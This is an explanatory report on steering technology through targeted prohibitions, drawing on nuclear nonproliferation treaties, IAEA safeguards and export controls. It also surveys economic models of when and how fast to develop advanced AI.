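# Steering technological progress by targeted prohibition, with nuclear nonproliferation as the model

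## What it means to prohibit a technology selectively

Governments seldom try to stop technological progress as a whole, but they fairly often use targeted prohibitions, which forbid one technology, or one step towards it, and leave related work legal. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, that armies generally do not fire expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, although hunters and police officers use them regularly. Some writers on weapons, artificial intelligence and the long-term future want governments to use such prohibitions deliberately against a handful of dangerous technologies and leave the rest free. As evidence that this can work, they usually cite the atomic bomb, which only nine states possess.

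States have built a regime for nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop a technology from spreading to actors who do not yet have it. Its core is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text online at UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). States without the bomb promise not to acquire one, and states with it promise not to pass it on. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that uranium and plutonium are not diverted from civilian programmes, and since 1974 the main exporting countries have kept lists of nuclear goods that they will sell only under such inspection. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

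The nonproliferation regime became the standard example because the bomb did not spread as other inventions of its time did. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that virtually every other invention of that era has spread throughout the world, including jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers, which arrived in the same decade. In 1963 President Kennedy was warning of 15 to 25 nuclear-capable states by the 1970s. Some two dozen countries have a degree of nuclear latency, meaning they could build a weapon fairly quickly but have not. On Robichaud's reading, most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same model when they argued that the world would probably need "something like an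 IAEA for superintelligence efforts", superintelligence being a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Can it work, and should anyone do it?

Anyone who wants to copy the nuclear model has to answer whether a prohibition can change the course of a technology and whether it should. Evidence on one question settles very little about the other. Robichaud thinks that blocking all further AI development would be undesirable "even if doing so were possible", which answers the second question and leaves the first open. It is equally coherent to believe that the world would be better without nuclear weapons and that no treaty will ever remove them.

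In 1946, a group of advisers to the US government drafted *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on the international control of atomic energy. They seriously considered a suggestion to abandon atomic energy and outlaw further research, on the grounds that the possible harm far outweighed the possible good. They rejected it because the benefits for electricity, medicine and research were too near to give up, and because they thought a total ban enforced by "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would exhaust the enforcers and provide no security.

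Scharre and Lamberth make a similar division, between the desirability and the feasibility of arms control, but by "desirability" they mean how much states want it, given a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness. They think states have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons, though more horrible, are far more useful to their owners. A ban could therefore do humanity a great deal of good and still score low on their scale. In this report, "should it?" is the question of whether the result would be good, and the reluctance of states is part of "can it work?"

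There are two main objections to the idea that selective prohibition can work. Some critics hold that no authority can enforce a ban against states or people determined to break it. Others hold that technology follows human wants, which no law removes, so someone will develop a forbidden invention anyway. The advisers of 1946 anticipated both objections. They worried about the army of inspectors, and they also wrote that policing cannot eliminate the "thirst to know" and that the industry behind atomic weapons is the same one people everywhere build to raise their standard of living.

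### One technology, two uses

Specialists call a technology dual-use if it has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. European Union law instead applies the term to items that can serve both civil and military purposes. Nuclear reactors and bombs are a clear example because they share fuel, machines and knowledge.

Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors today run best on uranium with about 5 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 93 per cent. Engineers enrich uranium, or raise its concentration of uranium-235, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. These drive the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands in series. Operators can use the same machines to make bomb material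 by feeding reactor fuel back in and enriching it further.

By the time uranium is ordinary civilian reactor fuel, 71 per cent of the work of enriching it to bomb grade is done. The physicist John Holdren calculates this in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, using separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from natural uranium, a kilogram of 5 per cent fuel takes 7.29 units and a kilogram of 93 per cent uranium, which is bomb grade, takes about 202. Someone who already has reactor fuel can make that kilogram of bomb-grade uranium from 19.7 kilograms of it. That fuel took about 144 units to produce (19.7 × 7.29), so only 58 more are needed.

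The scale of civilian enrichment also makes selective prohibition difficult. A large power reactor needs about 146,000 units of enrichment a year. A simple gun-type bomb with 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium needs about 10,000, and a more sophisticated implosion bomb needs half that. The centrifuges that supply one reactor could instead produce material for roughly 15 gun-type bombs a year, or 30 implosion bombs. Reactors also provide a second route to weapons material, because they turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or in weapons.

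Nuclear weapons and nuclear power share much of the same development path, so a government that wants to forbid only the weapons has to choose where on that path to draw the line. If it forbids only the last step, countries must rely mostly on each other's good faith for all the earlier ones. If it forbids enrichment altogether, it also takes away the fuel for power stations. The NPT's negotiators drew the line late on the path and gave every party a right to peaceful nuclear energy. As a result, in Robichaud's account, a state can honour all its obligations and still come very close to having a weapon.

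### The stages at which a rule can apply

Scharre and Lamberth classify arms control by stage of a weapon's life cycle: research, development, production, fielding and use. If fielding is replaced with possession, there is a real example of a rule for every stage.

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 is an example of selective prohibition in research. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, "exporter" includes researchers, and the controlled items include software and technology as well as equipment. A scientist who e-mails listed technology to a colleague outside the Union may therefore need official authorisation. The regulation leaves the scientist free to do the research but controls the sharing of results. Scharre and Lamberth also place the NPT early in the cycle because, they argue, it blocks access to the underlying technology. That is a bit too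 simple, since the treaty promises its members peaceful nuclear technology while withholding nuclear weapons and nuclear material that is not under inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans development. In UNODA's summary, its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans production, so its members may no longer make antipersonnel mines, or stockpile, transfer or use them, though they may still make mines that a vehicle sets off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned possession, requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019 after years of Russian violations, ending the treaty.

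A prohibition can cover only the last stage of a technology, its use, and leave the earlier stages unrestricted. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war but, as NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes, it did not ban developing, producing or stockpiling them. Governments closed those gaps only with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

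Prohibition has a different weakness at each stage. Rules on use leave everyone armed, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint over gas, submarines and the bombing of cities might have held better if armies had not had the weapons in stock when war began. Rules on research apply before any weapon exists, when nobody can cleanly separate harmful work from useful work, so they restrict more ordinary science. Governments have tended to avoid such rules. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the same study, Lamberth and Scharre find that none of the treaties European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships was meant to stop the spread of the underlying science, such as chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

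### How long a rule lasts and whom it binds

Two rules that apply at the same stage can still differ greatly in what they require. The Biological Weapons Convention is a permanent ban because it has no end date and exempts no member. A moratorium is a ban meant to last until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. President George H. W. Bush signed a one-year moratorium on antipersonnel mines in the early 1990s.

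Other rules limit numbers without forbidding anything outright. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Great Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France kept their capital ships but fixed the tonnage in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 to avoid the expense of an arms race. The treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear launchers from the 1970s onwards worked similarly.

A nonproliferation rule stops a technology from spreading but lets its current owners keep it. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China kept their bombs, with a promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Scharre and Lamberth call some such arrangements "security cartels". Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, agree not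 to export missile technology that many of them own themselves. The NPT fits that description only partly, because it includes the promise on disarmament. A cartel may make the world safer, but states outside it have good reason to ask whose safety comes first, and so whether the rule should exist, even when it works perfectly.

In practice these forms overlap. The naval treaty limited numbers for a fixed term, and it lapsed after 14 years because Japan would not renew it. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members made it indefinite only in 1995. Any member may still leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iranian lawmakers have registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which cites Al Jazeera, although Iran's official policy of renouncing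 nuclear weapons has not changed.

### Delay and elimination

People who disagree about whether bans "work" are often judging them against different goals. A ban can aim to delay a technology, so that it arrives later or stays in few hands for longer, or to eliminate it, so that it never arrives or that it disappears for good.

The nuclear regime has failed to eliminate nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. The regime seems to have done much better at limiting the spread of these weapons to new states. Scharre and Lamberth call it a tremendous success by the standards of what people expected in the 1960s, though they also think that nonproliferation regimes can at best slow the natural diffusion of technology. They argue that how much a regime slows diffusion depends on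 how hard it is for outsiders to build the technology themselves or adapt commercial products. Nuclear weapons are difficult to build, but drones have proved much easier, and their rapid spread has badly strained the missile regime.

An argument that a technology can't be permanently eliminated may not show that it can't be delayed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture holds that if technological effort does not stop, every important basic capability will eventually be obtained. If the conjecture is true, it rules out permanent elimination for as long as the effort continues, but it is consistent with a delay of fifty years. North Korea's bomb proves that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) cannot hold back every government, which seriously weakens a promise of elimination but weakens a claim about delay much less. Evidence that supports one goal may also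 fail to support the other. Only nine states have the bomb, but this is no evidence that a prohibition can prevent a first invention, because five of them had tested it before the treaty existed.

Eliminating a weapon can mean destroying the existing stock or erasing the knowledge of how to make more. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989, and states have removed more than 53 million antipersonnel mines from their arsenals since the Mine Ban Treaty, but the knowledge of how to make these weapons remains. A government that scraps a weapon would need months or years to build another. That delay may be short for a country that already has the nuclear material. Holdren cites estimates of between a month and a year for Iran to fabricate a bomb once it has enough enriched uranium. Keeping the material out of reach adds the time needed to produce it.

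The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Ten extra years before a weapon spreads are worth far more if defences or treaties mature in that time than if everyone waits.

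## The case for slowing or restricting some technologies

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early version of the modern argument for restraint in Wired (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule) because each might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which destroys one place, a self-copying organism may be impossible to stop once it is loose. Joy also thought that knowledge alone, which anyone can copy, might one day be enough to cause mass destruction, whereas a bomb-maker also needs uranium or plutonium, which people have to mine and refine.

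Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant leaving the most dangerous technologies undeveloped and, where necessary, no longer seeking the knowledge behind them. He reached this view by ruling out the alternatives. Moving to other planets would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might travel with the emigrants. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested fighting runaway nanomachines with protective ones, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that such a system would attack the biosphere itself.

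Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. On his account, Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them. Such a country has a selfish reason to hold back, since its own research would arm its enemies. This reasoning works only when a weapon is hard to develop but easy to copy. It fits nuclear weapons less well, because every new owner must produce or obtain its own fissile material.

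Joy expected relinquishment to be harder to verify than a nuclear ban would have been in 1945, because he thought military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable then. He overstated that separation, since reactors and bombs share much of the same technology and materials. But he correctly expected companies to lead the newer fields, so inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk.

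Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. Even if Kurzweil was wrong about inevitability, Joy's proposal is too broad, because it covers whole fields that include a great deal nobody should give up. Joy himself agreed that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. A usable version of relinquishment therefore has to pick out particular lines of work.

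### Inventions nobody can take back

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

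Nick Bostrom illustrates the role of luck by imagining that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could persuade his colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed students would work out the reason, and foreign scientists would make the discovery independently. Once people began destroying cities, police could confiscate glass and batteries but would miss some. Real nuclear bombs need material that is hard to produce, which is a result of physics rather than policy.

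Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve problems between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

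The thought experiment gives little support to bans that begin after a discovery, since every ban in the story fails. It better supports avoiding some discoveries in the first place. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and harmful, since permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he accepts giving up particularly dangerous directions, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Any enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would weaken the main barrier to building a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. This is about as clear a case for targeted prohibition as there is, because the harm is large and foreseeable and people already have another way to get the benefit.

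Bostrom doesn't think slowing or restricting particular technologies would be enough to protect against a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He argues that the world would also need extremely effective policing of individuals, probably with constant surveillance, and much stronger global governance. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the paper in which he makes this argument, says almost nothing about the dangers of those remedies.

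### Putting protection first

Even if people cannot avoid a dangerous technology forever, they may be able to develop protection against it first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, proposed in 2002, is to slow down harmful technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that reduce such risks. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) define the idea more narrowly as changing the relative timing of technologies to make use of the ways one reduces the risks of another. Bostrom's version requires sorting inventions into good and bad, while the newer one requires only knowing which of two related technologies should come first. Both are compatible with the completion conjecture, since inventions that are all bound to arrive can still arrive in a different order.

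Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as did permissive action links, the coded locks that began to reduce the risk of misuse of American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the danger, as seat belts and airbags do in cars. Substitutes give people the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The military resented the nuclear locks, took years to use them properly, and may even have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late often become useless.

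He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that developing them first would have prevented the massive epidemics in the Americas. Cryptographers are trying to get the order right with encryption by designing replacements for today's codes before anyone builds a large quantum computer, which could break most of the codes that protect communications now.

Sandberg is more hopeful about speeding up protective technologies than about slowing dangerous ones, partly because restraint requires everyone to agree. If ten laboratories can each release a risky organism, restraint fails as soon as one misjudges the risk, whereas a vaccine needs only one foundation willing to pay for it. Researchers also tend to follow new funding and resist cuts.

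This argument assumes that people can tell which technology is the dangerous one. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the peer-reviewed version of their argument under a new name, make this a condition for acting on it, along with having some power over the timing. They think both conditions sometimes hold. Sandberg gives discouraging examples of people misjudging a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim expected his machine gun to make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value and the censors let him publish it, but American engineers then used it for a stealth bomber.

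Sandberg argues that a technology's danger is easier to judge when it follows from the technology's defining feature. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more powerful than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The risk of making a potential pandemic virus more transmissible is also foreseeable. He has far less confidence in predictions about general-purpose technologies, which have many effects, both good and bad. Regulators who can't judge a whole field would do better to restrict a specific step within it, such as enhancing a virus.

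### Why the order matters

Suppose a harmful technology arrives in year 10, protection against it arrives in year 20, and each year in between carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. The table gives the total risk for other dates.

| Change | Harmful technology arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
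|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Harmful technology delayed by five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Protection brought forward by five years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Both delayed by five years | Year 15 | Year 25 | 10 | 9.6% |
| All research at two-thirds speed | Year 15 | Year 30 | 15 | 14.0% |
| All research at double speed | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |

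Delaying only the harmful technology nearly halves the risk, and so does bringing the protection forward. Delaying both gives people five more safe years at the start, which has some value to those who live through them, but it doesn't change the chance that the catastrophe eventually happens. A general slowdown of research increases the risk here, because it lengthens the dangerous period between the harmful technology's arrival and the protection's.

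This calculation assumes that delaying the technology doesn't delay the protection against it. If researchers can't develop the protection until they have the dangerous thing itself, as may happen with a vaccine against a new virus, a delay to the technology also delays the protection, and the risk goes back to 9.6 per cent. The example also assumes that all the danger comes from the years spent with the technology but without protection. If the danger is instead a 5 per cent chance that the first test goes disastrously wrong, postponing the test doesn't reduce the risk unless someone uses the time to make it safer.

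Techno-optimists dispute the size of the gap. They expect the progress that creates a threat to create the defence at about the same time, and if they are right, a prohibition sacrifices benefits for almost no gain in safety. Their view is plausible for many inventions but has been false for at least one very important one, nuclear weapons. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country has a shield that would stop a large nuclear missile attack. Bostrom thinks that adequate protection may sometimes be much harder to develop than the weapon, or that attackers may keep the advantage even when all the technology is mature. But differential development doesn't solve the problem in those cases either, because if the defence never arrives, delaying the weapon only postpones the danger.

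### When faster growth is safer

The last row of the table is close to the central idea of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The paper distinguishes state risk, which people face every year they spend at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established. If there is only state risk, faster growth can raise the danger in the near term but lowers the total, because society spends less time at each dangerous level.

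Wealth also makes people willing to give up more income for safety, because as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. So the yearly danger first rises and then falls as technology advances, a path economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the low-danger period arrive sooner.

Transition risk complicates the argument. Running dangerous experiments earlier doesn't change the total danger if people will run them anyway. But rushing the experiments raises the total if doing twice as many in a year more than doubles that year's danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk may then be limited, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they write that this rate "may easily be high".

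The result is an argument against slowing all technology, but not against delaying one dangerous line of research. The 2024 version limits it to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology equally. *AI acceleration*, in the techno-optimist newsletter Faster, Please!, cites the model as a reason why faster may be safer and calls faster AI "the solution to AI risk". The model doesn't cover that claim, because speeding up AI in particular is not sector-neutral.

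The wealth effect also works only if someone notices the danger and can pay to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent this, and that an AI whose values people fixed before they recognised the risk might never act to reduce it. Companies racing to build a dangerous product are not much like the far-sighted planner in these models.

### Learning before committing

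Another reason to go slowly is that people may learn more about a technology by waiting. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity but may also cause serious harm, in a society that learns about the harm over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt it gradually, since people can expand its use later if it proves safe but may be unable to undo the damage if it doesn't. When the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a more productive technology more slowly.

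Much of this argument depends on its assumption about learning. The economist Li Gan (2026) contrasts the result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* with that of Joshua Gans (2025), in whose model people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. People probably learn both through adoption and with time. Drug trials reveal some side effects only when more people take the drug, and others only after years have passed.

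In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad. The firm cannot scale back down. It cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period. The regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in, whereas a moratorium with a fixed end date doesn't respond to new evidence. A firm that goes slower than the cap does no damage, because its caution leaves it free to stop if bad news arrives.

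Charles Jones (2024) leaves learning out of his model, in which a planner decides how long to run a growth-boosting AI that carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, that the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, and that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. After T years the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T). If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life is then worth 6 + 0.1T. The product of the two is largest at T = 40, where it is 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, compared with 6 for never starting. The planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

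Now suppose that people tire of extra consumption more quickly, so that a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value stays below 7 however rich people become, so it is best to stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. The AI is the same in both cases, and the best time to stop depends almost entirely on how much people care about becoming much richer.

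### What delay costs people alive now

Jones's planner tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses mainly on that possibility. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, people who died during a delay might otherwise have lived for centuries. Bostrom compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient who will die without one.

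His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine from superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x then increases average remaining life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

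The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is between zero and a single-digit number of years. He favours an early launch when safety progress is very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because the risk soon falls. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many scenarios he would hurry to that point and pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

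How long to wait depends heavily on whose interests count. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) implies waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe AGI launch by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers reduce the chance of getting there. Bostrom considers only people now alive, about 2.5 per cent of whom die each year on his figures. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would count mainly the dangers that could end humanity, which might come to 0.1 per cent a year. If safety work improves the odds by 1 per cent a year, it is better to launch now on Bostrom's view and to wait on the second. Replying to critics of his paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible one.

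Maximising life expectancy is a questionable goal, even for people alive today. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails, and his recommended delays get longer when he allows for this aversion to risk. The old and the sick would also rationally choose an earlier date than the young and comfortable, but a global launch imposes one date on everyone. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

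Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, reply that nobody can enjoy its benefits if they are right. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also argue that a ban can be narrow. They would let people keep today's chatbots and would exempt medical AI that is adequately overseen and not dangerously general. To make up for lost progress, they would speed up work in other fields, such as nuclear power and biochemistry. They don't oppose technology in general, and think the US drug regulator kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves. Exemptions would greatly reduce the losses from a ban but not eliminate them. If only a superintelligence could reverse ageing, for example, people who died waiting would still have lost a great deal.

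*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that delaying advanced AI by another year might well reduce total risk, but delaying it by hundreds of years would not, because other dangerous technologies would arrive in the meantime. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas treats indefinite restraint as a backup strategy that becomes more attractive the more pessimistic people are about making advanced AI safe.

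### Making use of the time

Some proposals from 2026 would slow AI only enough for safety research to catch up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that slower gains in capability could give safety work another year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested several measures, including a cap of 1 per cent a month on the existential risk that each leading company may create. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a cap as differential development inside one laboratory, which divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models.

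Gan takes the danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements rather than measurements. At full speed, the laboratory would need 18 months to go from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of losing control of it. Any reduction in the danger has to come from safety research, because slowing down alone leaves each new step as dangerous as before and exposes people to risky models for longer. To stay under the cap, the laboratory must halve the danger almost six times over, which would take about 17 months even if it used all its compute for safety. A rival could overtake it if any advance came more than 12 months late, so it has 30 months in all. The plan can therefore work only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

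If the laboratory did its safety research first, it could then repeat the original development path with a smaller share of its compute, since its total compute would have grown in the meantime. It could use some of the rest for further safety work. Gan calculates that such a policy would leave an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. In the companion paper, Gan also considers moving compute from customers to safety without delaying any new model. Customers lose less that way, but the risk falls only from 75 to 51 per cent. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and a regulator would have to set the cap and the deadline before finding out.

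## How inspections and export controls keep bomb material scarce

Governments can delay a technology only if its developers need something that governments can withhold. Governments could not withhold knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons for long. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that a 1949 US intelligence report expected the first Soviet bomb by mid-1953 and no earlier than 1950. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Most forecasters between 1949 and 1964, inside and outside government, thought new states would inevitably get the bomb.

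Governments can withhold fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. It is a chokepoint, an input that a technology cannot do without and that is scarce and visible enough to control. The enrichment and reprocessing plants that produce it are large and expensive and need specialised equipment, and few countries can build one without buying something abroad. The plants are also hard to hide, though some states have hidden them for years.

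From the 1950s the United States nevertheless shared civilian nuclear facilities widely under a programme called Atoms for Peace. By the time diplomats negotiated the NPT, many countries had or wanted plants for legitimate reasons. Owners would not give up their plants, so any control on bomb material had to work by monitoring the plants.

### What the treaty asks of its members

In the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that UNODA publishes, Article I bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from passing the bomb on or helping a state without nuclear weapons to get it. Article II bars the other members from acquiring the bomb or seeking help to make it.

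Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a member cannot justify building a bomb by saying it is for digging canals. Governments took that use seriously in the 1960s. Under Article V, members without nuclear weapons were to receive the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspections, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It also bars all members, including those with nuclear weapons, from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material, unless the material involved is under safeguards. This trade rule covers only that material, not the buyer's whole programme,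 so a country outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one beside it without putting the seller in breach.

In return, the states without weapons got Article IV, which recognises the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no deadline, and members have quarrelled over it ever since. Article X lets members leave but requires them to explain their reasons to the other members and to the UN Security Council.

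The IAEA can count uranium, but no inspectors check whether the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their promise to disarm. These states do let inspectors into some civilian plants under what the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls voluntary offers, partly to answer the complaint that inspections put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each state chooses which plants to offer and can withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that the material it had checked in these five countries had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

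### One shipment through the system

When a European company wants to sell machinery for a reactor-fuel factory to a country without nuclear weapons, its government first has to decide whether the treaty covers the goods. The treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for such uses but does not define the phrase. Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition, according to a paper for the NPT Review Conference (2000). A Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, led the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. It drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards.

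The committee also agreed on conditions of sale, which a paper for the NPT Review Conference (2005) sets out. The buyer may not use the goods for nuclear explosives. A buyer outside the treaty must accept IAEA safeguards on them, and nobody may resell them to another buyer outside the treaty who refuses the same terms. A committee document reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) describes these understandings as having "no status in international law". Each government adopts them unilaterally.

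The company's government would then consult the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of exporting countries. Under the *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), suppliers should sell trigger-list goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if it has accepted safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. The guidelines allow exceptions when an existing plant could not run safely without the goods. A second set of guidelines covers dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, which an ordinary factory might also order.

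The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that each government grants or refuses the licence under its own law. A government that refuses a sale tells the rest of the group, so that a rival company doesn't take the order. This "no undercut" policy matters because no central authority can overrule a government that approves a bad sale.

The buyer's government should have told the IAEA about the factory when it decided to build it, before the exporting government grants the licence. Until 1992 the rules let it wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, when the building would be nearly finished. Once inspectors have the design, they compare it with the factory itself.

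When uranium arrives, the factory measures it and records any difference from the sender's figure, such as 5 kilograms if the sender recorded 100 kilograms in a drum and the factory measures 95. The IAEA also matches the exports that one country reports with the imports that another reports. From time to time, the operator takes stock and compares the result with its books. A factory that began the year with 1,000 kilograms, received 400 and shipped 380 should have 1,020 kilograms. If the operator measures 1,017, the 3-kilogram difference is "material unaccounted for".

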